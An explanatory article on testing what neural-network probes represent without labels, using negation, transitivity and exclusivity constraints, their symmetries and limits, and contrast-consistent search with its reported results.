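# Checking what a neural network represents without labels: negation, exclusivity, transitivity and rules of legality as tests

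## What is a structural check, and why use one without labels?

A structural check tests a claim about what a neural network represents without using correct answers, by relying on relations that the claimed quantity must obey. For example, if a pattern inside a language model tracks whether a sentence is true, it should give opposite readings for "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals". We can check this without knowing which sentence is true. Similarly, a claimed ranking cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A, and a claimed record of a board game must show a position that legal moves can reach. Such checks belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, where correct answers are often unavailable.

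### Activations, features and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a series of computations called layers, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "banana" a low one. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which an activation contains 8,192 numbers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers often record the activation at the last token, where it can draw on the whole text.

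A feature is a property of the input that a simple function can read from the activation. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a small research team on the online forum LessWrong, includes this simplicity in the definition. Without it, the definition would rule out very little, because a complicated enough function could compute many properties from the activation that the network itself never computed. The function is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with fixed weights that define a direction.

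A probe is a function of this kind that a researcher has fitted. It stands apart from the model and receives the activation alone, never the text. A common form is

r(x) = σ(w · a(x) + b),

where a(x) is the activation for input x, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to looking at a brain scan of someone who is considering a claim and inferring from the scan whether they believe it.

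A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for directions without choosing a property in advance. They train this second network to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Training needs no labels, because the target is the activation itself. Someone then reads the texts that activate a given direction and proposes a name for it, such as "legal language". That name is a hypothesis about what the direction represents, and it needs testing as much as a probe does.

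### How researchers judge a probe when they have labels

A label is the correct answer for an input, supplied from outside the model. In the standard recipe, as *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes it, researchers collect texts with and without some concept, record an activation for each text, and attach the text's label to it. They then fit a linear probe to one part of the collection and score it on the rest.

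A probe must be scored on examples it was not fitted to. In a space of 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 100 points perfectly even when both groups come from the same distribution, as Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. *From Behavior to Mechanism* had 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers for each, so a perfect fit was certain. The paper therefore fitted its probe on four fifths of the prompts and scored it on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. It also shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer, and required the real accuracy to beat the scores from shuffled labels.

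Even a probe that scores well on unseen data might have created the distinction itself instead of finding it in the network. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Their truth probes then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights. The probes therefore had not created the distinction on their own.

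A probe may also score well because the text gives the answer away. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probes with a "floor", the score that simple surface properties of the input already achieve. Published probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only short strings from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes' scores are very little evidence about the model. In contrast, truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations reached 0.97, while the floor was at chance (0.49).

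### Where the labels run out

All of those scores depend on labels, and many of the questions that make people want to look inside a model have none. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that free will, string theory and most future events are equally unusable as test items, although we would like to know how a model represents them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies methods meant for tasks beyond human ability. Measuring how often the methods fail required tasks whose answers people know, with those answers hidden from the methods during training. On a task that really was beyond human ability, nobody could compute the score that reveals these failures.

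Even when labels exist, they can be wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a gender-prediction task on which pretrained models do far better than people. The human labels were perfectly consistent with one another but only 60% accurate on the test set. A probe that matched them exactly would have learned the human errors.

Labels pose a subtler problem when the claim is about a model's beliefs, because they record facts rather than what the model believes. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, a probe that reads its belief correctly will disagree with the label and be marked wrong. Researchers avoid this by using well-settled claims, on which a capable model is probably right, but many other properties coincide with truth on such claims. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners" among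 them. In earlier work, they had found an example in probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to high accuracy on true and false sentences, none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences.

Facts outside a model can't supply labels for its preferences. Hänni's example is a model that assigns utilities, which are numbers for how good it rates various outcomes. Nobody has a list of the right numbers to train a probe on, but we can still write down how utilities must relate to each other and search the activations for something that satisfies those relations.

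### Structural constraints

A structural constraint is a relation between the values of a quantity on several inputs that must hold if the quantity is what someone claims it to be. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a general form. Whenever some inputs stand in a relation P, their correct answers stand in a relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …).

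A person can use the check without knowing the answers y, as long as they can verify P and Q. For negation, P is "x₂ is the negation of x₁" and Q is "the probabilities of the two sum to one". Fluri and colleagues gave another example three years before the 2026 football World Cup. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

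Software engineers have used this approach, called metamorphic testing, since 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains it with squaring. A program that computes squares should return the same result for a number and its negative, and you can check this for a long number without knowing its square. A single relation like this can test millions of inputs without any labels.

A probe that reads truth must satisfy the constraint, so a probe that violates it does not read truth. Satisfying the constraint does not prove that a probe reads truth, because other features may satisfy it too. Suppose a probe responds only to the word "not", giving 0.95 to sentences without it and 0.05 to sentences with it. This probe satisfies the negation rule on "Cats are mammals" and its denial, but also on "Cats are reptiles" and its denial, where it gives 0.95 to the falsehood. The Stanford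 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a similar example: if you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you cannot have bought six oranges, but you could have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Passing a check is still some evidence, and its strength depends on the check's power, which is the probability that it would have rejected a reading that is wrong in a stated way.

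### What else a violation can refute

A failed prediction does not always refute the hypothesis being tested. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued a century ago that a hypothesis cannot be tested alone, because its predictions also depend on background assumptions. When a prediction fails, the experiment does not show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong. Astronomers who found Uranus off its predicted path kept Newton's mechanics, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by postulating a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet exists.

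A negation check makes several assumptions of this kind. One is that the two inputs are negations of each other. "All birds can fly" and "All birds cannot fly" are not, because both are false on the ordinary reading of the second. Mismatched inputs can produce false failures. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on language-model outputs using 36 relations, many of them rewordings that should have left the answer unchanged. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only around 60% were real faults. Some of the rest came from rewordings that had changed the meaning. A negation check also assumes that the statement has a definite truth value, which many political opinions lack.

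Another assumption is that the model has processed the sentence properly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, say that the model must be capable of evaluating whether the input is true and must do so on that input. Bao and colleagues found signs that results depend heavily on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them, with labels, on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with the older and smaller Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed such failures to the probing methods. Bao and colleagues attributed them to inconsistency in the models, because the choice among four kinds of probe made little difference on the more capable ones. The comparison makes it hard to blame the probes alone. But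 success meant only beating chance, and Llama-2-7B may still have a consistent representation that all four probes missed.

A check can also fail because of a poor probe. A probe fitted to few examples gives noisy readings, and two noisy readings will seldom sum to exactly one, so whoever runs the check has to say in advance how large a gap counts as a violation. After a violation, it is sensible to change one thing at a time (the wording, the model, the fitting method) and see whether the failure goes away.

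### Three uses of the same rule

Researchers use constraints in three different ways, and people often mistake a result from one for a result from another. An invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose a researcher has fitted a probe to labelled affirmative sentences and tests it by checking whether its outputs for a sentence and its negation sum to one. The probe outputs 0.93 for "Cats are mammals" and 0.88 for "Cats are not mammals", which sum to 1.81. If the background assumptions hold, this probe does not track truth. It may respond to how often "cats" and "mammals" occur together. The model might still represent truth in some other direction.

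Now suppose the researcher has no labels and uses the rule to fit the probe in the first place. The constraint becomes a training objective. For each contrast pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in asserting or denying the same thing, the researcher computes a penalty,

(r(x⁺) − (1 − r(x⁻)))²,

where x⁺ is the assertion and x⁻ the denial. With the readings above, the penalty is (0.93 − 0.12)², or about 0.66. The researcher adjusts the weights until the readings are, say, 0.95 and 0.06 and the penalty is 0.0001. Readings of 0.06 and 0.95 would have done just as well, so the penalty cannot settle which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues built contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth in activations without labels, around this penalty.

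The third use needs no probe. The researcher asks the model in two separate conversations how likely each sentence is, and gets 97% for "Cats are mammals" and 40% for "Cats are not mammals". The constraint now tests the model's outputs, and the violation means that at least one of the two figures is wrong. Fluri and colleagues ran checks of this type on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights does not change who should win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The check exposed these errors even though no person could have supplied the right evaluation. An inconsistency in a model's outputs does not by itself show what its activations contain, and consistent outputs do not show that a probe is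 reliable.

Once a check has been used for training, it can no longer serve as a test on the same data. If the researcher has adjusted the weights until the cat readings sum to 1.01, the sum shows only that the adjustment worked. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how badly this kind of circularity can mislead. They took brain scans of people judging pictures of objects, used all the scans to pick out the responsive spots, and only then divided the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the task the person was doing, each with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they made the selection using separate data, accuracy dropped to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was the real effect.

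*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the blanket rule that using data twice invalidates an inference, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues condemn reuse only where the test statistic is not independent of the selection criterion. Philosophers still disagree about whether evidence counts for more when a theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (*Prediction versus Accommodation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). On any of these views, reuse is clearly a problem when a consistency test is applied to a probe trained for consistency, because the test measures the same quantity that training made small.

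Fresh contrast pairs can show that a probe's consistency was not an accident of the training pairs. For example, the probe might output 0.91 and 0.12 on a pair about whales that was not in its training data. But a probe that detects only the word "not" could be just as consistent on that pair. To distinguish it from a probe that detects truth, the researcher needs something that training did not reward, such as a different constraint or a handful of labels.

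## How many wrong readings can a constraint leave standing?

A structural check can reject almost every wrong reading and still leave too many to identify the right one. Ten statements and their negations make 20 sentences. If a reading assigns true or false to each sentence, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible readings. Negation consistency requires exactly one true sentence in each pair, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 readings. Random coin flips would therefore pass only once in 1,024 attempts on average, but only one of the 1,024 passing readings is right about all ten statements.

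The check therefore rejects 99.9% of random readings, which gives it high power against them. It does badly at identification, which means ruling out every candidate except the claimed feature, because 1,023 wrong candidates also pass. Adding more questions raises the power but makes identification harder. With 100 pairs, a random reading has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of passing, yet about 10³⁰ readings pass.

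Power also depends on which wrong reading we have in mind. Suppose a researcher thinks a probe is equally likely to track truth, to track the absence of the word "not", or to produce noise. The probe then passes the check on ten pairs. A perfect truth probe was certain to pass, and so was a perfect "not" probe, while noise had a chance of 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the probe tracks truth rises from one third to

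1 / (1 + 1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.4998.

It can never exceed one half, no matter how many pairs of this kind the researcher adds. The check rules out nearly all noise, but it cannot rule out a reading that only detects the word "not".

Probes usually give numbers between 0 and 1 instead of true or false, but the same thing happens. If two readings are independent and spread evenly over that range, their sum falls within 0.1 of one 19% of the time. Ten such pairs would all do so about once in 16 million attempts. But infinitely many sets of readings would still pass, including one that gives 0.5 to every sentence.

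### Orders and exclusive options

We can count rankings in the same way. For n items there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to compare, and each comparison can go either way. Only n! (n factorial) of the complete sets of comparisons are consistent, one for each possible order of the items. With three items, only two of the eight sets fail: A above B, B above C and C above A, or the same cycle in reverse. A random set of comparisons passes three times out of four, so passing a transitivity check on three items is very weak evidence. Passing with ten items is strong evidence against random answers, but over three million different orders would pass.

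A question with four options, exactly one of which is correct, has 16 true/false assignments and four that pass. (Mutual exclusivity alone would also allow the assignment in which every option is false.)

| Case | All readings | Readings that pass | Chance that a random reading passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 statements with negations | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Order of 3 items | 8 | 6 | 3 in 4 |
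| Order of 5 items | 1,024 | 120 | about 1 in 9 |
| Order of 10 items | 35,184,372,088,832 | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 question with 4 options | 16 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 questions with 4 options | 1,099,511,627,776 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 1 million |

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, express these counts in bits. They define the informativeness of a constraint as

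I = −log₂(satisfying assignments / all assignments).

A negation pair gives 1 bit of information. A complete reading of 20 sentences requires 20 bits, so ten pairs give half of them and leave 1,024 possible readings. The paper's version of transitivity gives only 0.193 bits because it is a one-way rule. For example, if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal. Seven of the eight true-or-false assignments to those three statements satisfy the rule. The paper also proves that a constraint is maximally informative only if exactly one assignment satisfies it, which means the constraint specifies every answer.

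Satisfying a constraint with probability 0.9 is a better result for negation, where chance is 0.5, than for transitivity, where chance is 0.875. Richardson and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far a model has moved from the chance level towards perfection, which turns 0.9 into 0.8 for negation and 0.2 for transitivity. They tested the outputs of 12 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the models beat chance on only 16% to 23% of the negation examples, so the negation check does catch failures in real models.

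For some concepts we can write down every relation that matters, and wrong readings still pass. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, discusses theorems showing that a set of answers satisfies certain axioms if and only if some probability distribution or utility function could have produced it. A model that passes all the axioms "cannot be rejected on rationality grounds by any further test of the same data". But Andrews also points out that the beliefs and utilities behind the answers could be arbitrary. For example, a forecaster who gives rain 90% and no rain 10% passes, and so does one who swaps the two numbers.

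### Symmetries

The two forecasters illustrate a general problem. Take any reading that satisfies negation consistency and swap true and false throughout. Each pair still contains one true sentence and one false one, so the swapped reading passes too. For probabilities, if r(x⁺) + r(x⁻) = 1, then

(1 − r(x⁺)) + (1 − r(x⁻)) = 2 − 1 = 1.

A symmetry of a constraint is a relabelling that turns every reading that satisfies the constraint into another that satisfies it. A check based on that constraint alone can't distinguish a reading from its relabelled version, even with more data, because the equation above holds for every pair.

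Swapping true and false in the third pair alone is also a symmetry. We can turn any of the 1,024 surviving readings into any other by swapping some of the pairs, so negation consistency gives us no reason to prefer the right one. For orders, the simplest symmetry is reversal. If A ranks above B and B above C, reading the list from the bottom gives another transitive order, so a transitivity test can't distinguish a probe for how bad things are from a probe for how good they are.

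Other symmetries change the scale. Hänni notes that applying any function t with t(1 − u) = 1 − t(u), so that t is antisymmetric around the point (½, ½), preserves negation consistency. For example, t(u) = 3u² − 2u³ turns readings of 0.8 and 0.2 into about 0.9 and 0.1, which still sum to one. Negation consistency is therefore not enough to establish that a probe is calibrated, meaning that statements it puts at 80% are true 80% of the time.

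A constraint can rule out one wrong reading and still allow others. If exactly one of four options is correct, a reading that swaps true and false marks three options as true, so the check catches it. The check misses a reading that always marks the option after the correct one, or the first option when the last is correct.

Labels also break symmetries. If we know one of the ten answers, 512 of the 1,024 readings remain, and we need all ten to get down to one. But if we have some reason besides the constraint to think that either a given reading or its complete reversal is right, a single label is enough to tell which.

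### Searching a model for features that fit

Hänni's team proposed a general method for finding concepts in a network by using constraints as training objectives. The researcher writes down relations that the concept satisfies, such as f(not Q) = 1 − f(Q) for an unknown feature f and a statement Q, and searches the model for a feature that makes a weighted total of the penalties small. For instance, one could combine the squared penalty for negation with a second term and minimise

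L(f) = λ₁ Σ (1 − f(Q) − f(not Q))² − λ₂ Var(f),

where the sum runs over the contrast pairs, Var(f) is the variance of the feature's values over a set of inputs, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights. The variance term rewards features that differ between inputs, so it counts against a feature that gives 0.5 to everything.

A label also counts as a relation, so knowing that "2+2 is 4" is true adds f("2+2 is 4") = 1. Hänni treats the number of relations as a rough measure of how much information the researcher has to supply. If a few relations are enough to find a concept, it must be very natural for the model, whereas a concept that a probe needs thousands of labels to find is natural in a much weaker sense.

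Before trusting the result, the researcher should look for other features that would also score well, and add relations that the intended concept satisfies and the others violate. In one of Hänni's examples, a network has learned to predict how a physical system moves, and we want to know whether it represents energy. We can look for a feature that stays constant over time within each run but differs between runs. Energy fits this description, but so do momentum and any weighted sum of the two. Hänni says the search might return such mixtures. He also admits that the axioms for utilities have a similar weakness, because the expected value of any random quantity satisfies them.

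Each added relation is an assumption about how the model represents concepts. With too many relations, the search may look for something the model doesn't contain, and with too few it may find the wrong thing. In Hänni's words, the description must be "violated by anything else at least as natural for the model" as the intended concept. This condition is demanding, and Hänni's post gives no way to verify it. When Hänni wrote the post, the team had not yet run any of the new experiments it proposed.

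### Ramsification and Newman's objection

Hänni compares the approach to Ramsification, a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1929 and gives meaning to the new terms of a theory through what the theory says about them. Hänni borrows a toy theory: electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Suppose we understand tickling and lightning but not "electron" or "charge". We replace the two unknown terms with variables and say only that there are some things X and some property Y such that Xs have Y, things with Y tickle you, and Xs cause lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) gives the general form. A theory Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ), with observational terms O and theoretical terms T, becomes

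∃t₁, …, tₘ Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ).

The claim behind a structural search has the same form, namely that this model has a feature f such that f(not Q) = 1 − f(Q) for all these pairs. The version Hänni has in mind also tolerates errors, by choosing the meanings that make the most sentences of the theory true.

Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world and nothing about its qualities. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, found a serious flaw in claims of this form. Two systems have the same structure if we can match their members one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their counterparts in the other are. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure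 as the group.

If all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know almost nothing about the world except how many objects it contains. A relation, in Russell's sense, is a collection of pairs, so we can create one by listing whichever pairs we like. For example, if the structure has one object related to each of three others, we can take any four objects, pick one, and pair it with the rest. We can give any structure to any collection of the right size in this way.

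The same argument applies to a network. If the 20 sentences in our example produce 20 different activations, a lookup table on those activations can produce any of the 1,048,576 readings, including the 1,024 that satisfy negation. So for practically any network, trained or not, some function of the activations satisfies negation consistency.

Newman found that excluding relations defined by lists or lookup tables achieved little. Suppose we call the four objects a, α, β and γ. We can then produce the desired structure with a rule that two objects are related if their names come from different alphabets. The rule is trivial, but to exclude it we would have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no basis for that when we know only which objects the relations connect. For a restriction to work, he said, it must apply to the objects in question, and it must not be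 possible to prove in advance that the permitted relations can produce any structure whatever.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the objection proves. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two interpretations of Russell's position. If we replace every non-logical term with a variable, the objection holds, and we know only how many objects there are. If our knowledge instead singles out one structure, it is far from trivial, because we know how the objects relate to each other and lack only their identities. A negation check falls between these two cases, because the researcher knows what the sentences mean and which ones contradict each other, but the constraint does not determine which member of each pair is true.

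### Does it help to allow only simple features?

To deal with contrived meanings, Hänni proposes searching only among features that the network has learned, and in practice among simple functions of its activations. Researchers are better placed than Russell, who had no access to the unperceived world, because they have the activations and can test whether a simple function of them produces a given reading. The restriction therefore applies to the objects in question, as Newman required. Counting can partly settle whether it excludes enough wrong readings.

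Consider directions in activation space, and say that a direction marks x⁺ as true if it scores x⁺ higher than x⁻. A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of different answer sheets that such directions can produce for n pairs in d dimensions, as long as the activations have no special alignment:

2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For ten pairs in three dimensions the total is 92, so the restriction removes more than nine tenths of the 1,024 survivors. In ten or more dimensions it removes none of them. An activation with 8,192 numbers has far more dimensions than that, and even with 16,384 pairs, directions could still produce half of all possible answer sheets. Real activations do have special alignments, which makes these figures upper limits. But a restriction to linear features does little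 unless the pairs greatly outnumber the dimensions or the researcher adds some further demand for simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights.

No amount of data removes the complete reversal. Flipping the sign of every weight and of the constant in a linear probe changes its output from r to 1 − r, so the reversed probe is exactly as simple as the original.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a test of whether a network carries out a certain algorithm, without restricting the test to linear features. Researchers match parts of the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then copy one of those parts from one input's activation into another's and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm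 under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. They also tried the test on language models with random weights, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. The output changed as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time, although the models had learned nothing. This result is closely related to Newman's, and it shows that intervening on activations, though more demanding than reading out a feature, does not avoid the problem if any matching is allowed.

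The same experiments provide some support for simplicity as a criterion. As training progressed, Sutter and colleagues could get perfect agreement with simpler matchings. How simply a feature can be read out may therefore be evidence of what the network has learned, even where the fact that it can be read out is not. However, they found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and restricting the matching to linear functions assumes that networks store information linearly.

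Whether networks represent concepts linearly is unsettled. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that the assumption is appealing because information that a linear function can read is probably easy for later parts of the system to use. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have been found to store them non-linearly. The paper reports no known case of a non-linear representation playing the role of a variable in a pretrained large language model's computation. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If the model's representation of truth were non-linear, a linear search could miss it and return something else that obeys the rules.

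Later layers may ignore a feature that they could easily use. Philosophers who explain representation by a match in structure generally require more than the match, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), and many require that the system be able to exploit it. A related defence of Ramsey's method counts only natural or causally significant properties. The philosopher William Demopoulos replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a theory can make significant claims about unnatural properties too. That is a worry for structural searches, because what we want to know about a model, such as whether it believes a statement, need not be among its most natural features.

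### Disentangled representations

Machine-learning researchers met the same difficulty when studying disentangled representations, a topic unrelated to truth. A disentangled representation describes data with a list of numbers, each of which tracks one underlying factor. For pictures of a shape, one number might give its horizontal position and another its size. In the late 2010s, researchers tried several methods of learning such lists from unlabelled pictures, mostly by penalising statistical dependence between the numbers.

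Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions. Suppose the true factors z₁, …, z_d are independent and there are at least two of them. Then infinitely many reversible functions f mix them completely, so that a change in any one factor changes every number in f(z), and yet f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z. A case with two factors makes this easy to see. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, so do

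(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell whether position and size generated them or two mixtures of position and size did. So independence has symmetries, just as negation does. The theorem also covers distributions that, unlike the bell curve, change when rotated.

The theorem allows for every possible way of generating data, so a method might still succeed on real pictures if its built-in assumptions suited them. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The methods largely achieved the independence they aimed for, but the random starting point and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The researchers also found no way to pick out the good models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of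 Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

This result concerns methods that learn from separate, unrelated pictures, so it does not carry over directly to contrast pairs. Locatello and colleagues mention that other methods use known relations between the factors in different samples, and a contrast pair supplies such a relation. The relation rules out every feature that stays the same across the pair, such as the topic, but not the presence of the word "not". Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues later proved theorems about how many other features can satisfy the objective of contrast-consistent search.

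## How can negation find a truth direction without labels?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a probe to unlabelled contrast pairs so that a statement and its denial get opposite readings. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022, reasoning that truth obeys the negation rule and that few other features in a language model are likely to. But the negation rule alone leaves 1,024 candidate readings for ten pairs. If CCS finds truth, something besides the rule must help single out the correct reading, and later researchers have tried to identify it.

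### The procedure

The researcher writes each yes-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. Any two answers that exclude each other work, so a film review can end in "positive" or "negative". The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ for two main reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A probe that merely read the last word would satisfy the negation rule perfectly, so the researcher has to remove that difference first. This means averaging the activations of all the texts that end in "Yes", doing the same for "No", and subtracting each average from its own side:

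ã(x⁺) = a(x⁺) − μ⁺ and ã(x⁻) = a(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Suppose that, along some direction, the word "Yes" adds 5 and "No" subtracts 5, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. We pair each of four questions with both answers, and the right answer is yes for the first two questions and no for the last two. The "Yes" texts then score 6, 6, 4 and 4, and the "No" texts score −6, −6, −4 and −4. Subtracting each group's average, 5 or −5, leaves 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the "Yes" texts and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for the "No" texts, so only the effect of truth remains.

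The probe has the usual form, r(x) = σ(w · ã(x) + b). Training adjusts w and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss is the average over all pairs of

L = [r(x⁺) + r(x⁻) − 1]² + [min(r(x⁺), r(x⁻))]².

The first term, the consistency loss, is the squared penalty for breaking the negation rule. The second, the confidence loss, is the square of the smaller reading. Burns and colleagues also interpret it as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. A few pairs of readings show why CCS needs both terms:

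| r(x⁺), r(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could reach zero consistency loss by giving 0.5 to every text, and zero confidence loss by giving 0 to every text, so neither loss is enough on its own.

Training starts from random weights and can end in a poor solution, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged the probe's two estimates that the answer is yes:

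p = ½ [r(x⁺) + 1 − r(x⁻)].

Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is yes.

This average exceeds 0.5 exactly when r(x⁺) is larger than r(x⁻). Since σ is an increasing function and b is the same for both texts, the answer is yes exactly when

w · (ã(x⁺) − ã(x⁻)) > 0.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that only the difference between the two activations matters. Readings of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore still produce a "yes", even though each reading on its own would mark its text as true. They also advise against treating the readings as probabilities. When they applied CCS to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, on one set of yes-no questions, the readings were much more confident for activations from the encoder, which processes the input, than for those from the decoder, which produces the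 output. Yet accuracy was 52% with the encoder and 98% with the decoder.

### Which end of the scale means "true"?

The readings (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) have the same loss, so CCS cannot distinguish a truth probe from its reversal, which we get by flipping the signs of w and b.

(Strictly, that flip turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, for which the loss is 0.02. The original confidence loss depends only on the smaller reading, so it is slightly lower for pairs that sum to less than one. This has nothing to do with truth, and Farquhar and colleagues later introduced a symmetric version under which both pairs have a loss of 0.02.)

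Burns and colleagues used labels to choose between the two interpretations. For each test set, they computed the accuracy under both and reported the higher one. They also described a way to choose the sign without labels, using conjunctions, but did not use it for their scores. Labels are still commonly used for this step. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false statements in generated text, trains its CCS probe without labels and then uses labels to choose the score's sign. Canavan and colleagues also used labels to choose the sign.

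Choosing a probe's sign takes few labels. If the probe separates the answers correctly on 71% of questions, one random label will give the right sign 71% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 labels will give it about 99% of the time. So 25 labels could be enough, provided the questions are representative.

But using labels to choose the sign affects what we should compare the accuracy with. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so its accuracy would average 50% with a random sign, but it averages more with the better sign. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, random directions with the better sign averaged 64% across five datasets and four sets of activations, and 73% on the model DeBERTa. CCS averaged 71% overall, and probes trained with labels averaged 87%. So CCS was 21 points better than guessing, but only 7 points better than random directions with the better sign.

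### The original test

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, choosing the likelier ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. For comparison they used the models' own "zero-shot" answers, meaning answers given without any worked examples in the prompt. These answers often leaned towards one option, so the researchers calibrated them by moving the threshold until half the answers fell on each side. (Calibration here means only this balancing, not agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies.) They also trained a probe with labels as a ceiling. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

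| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

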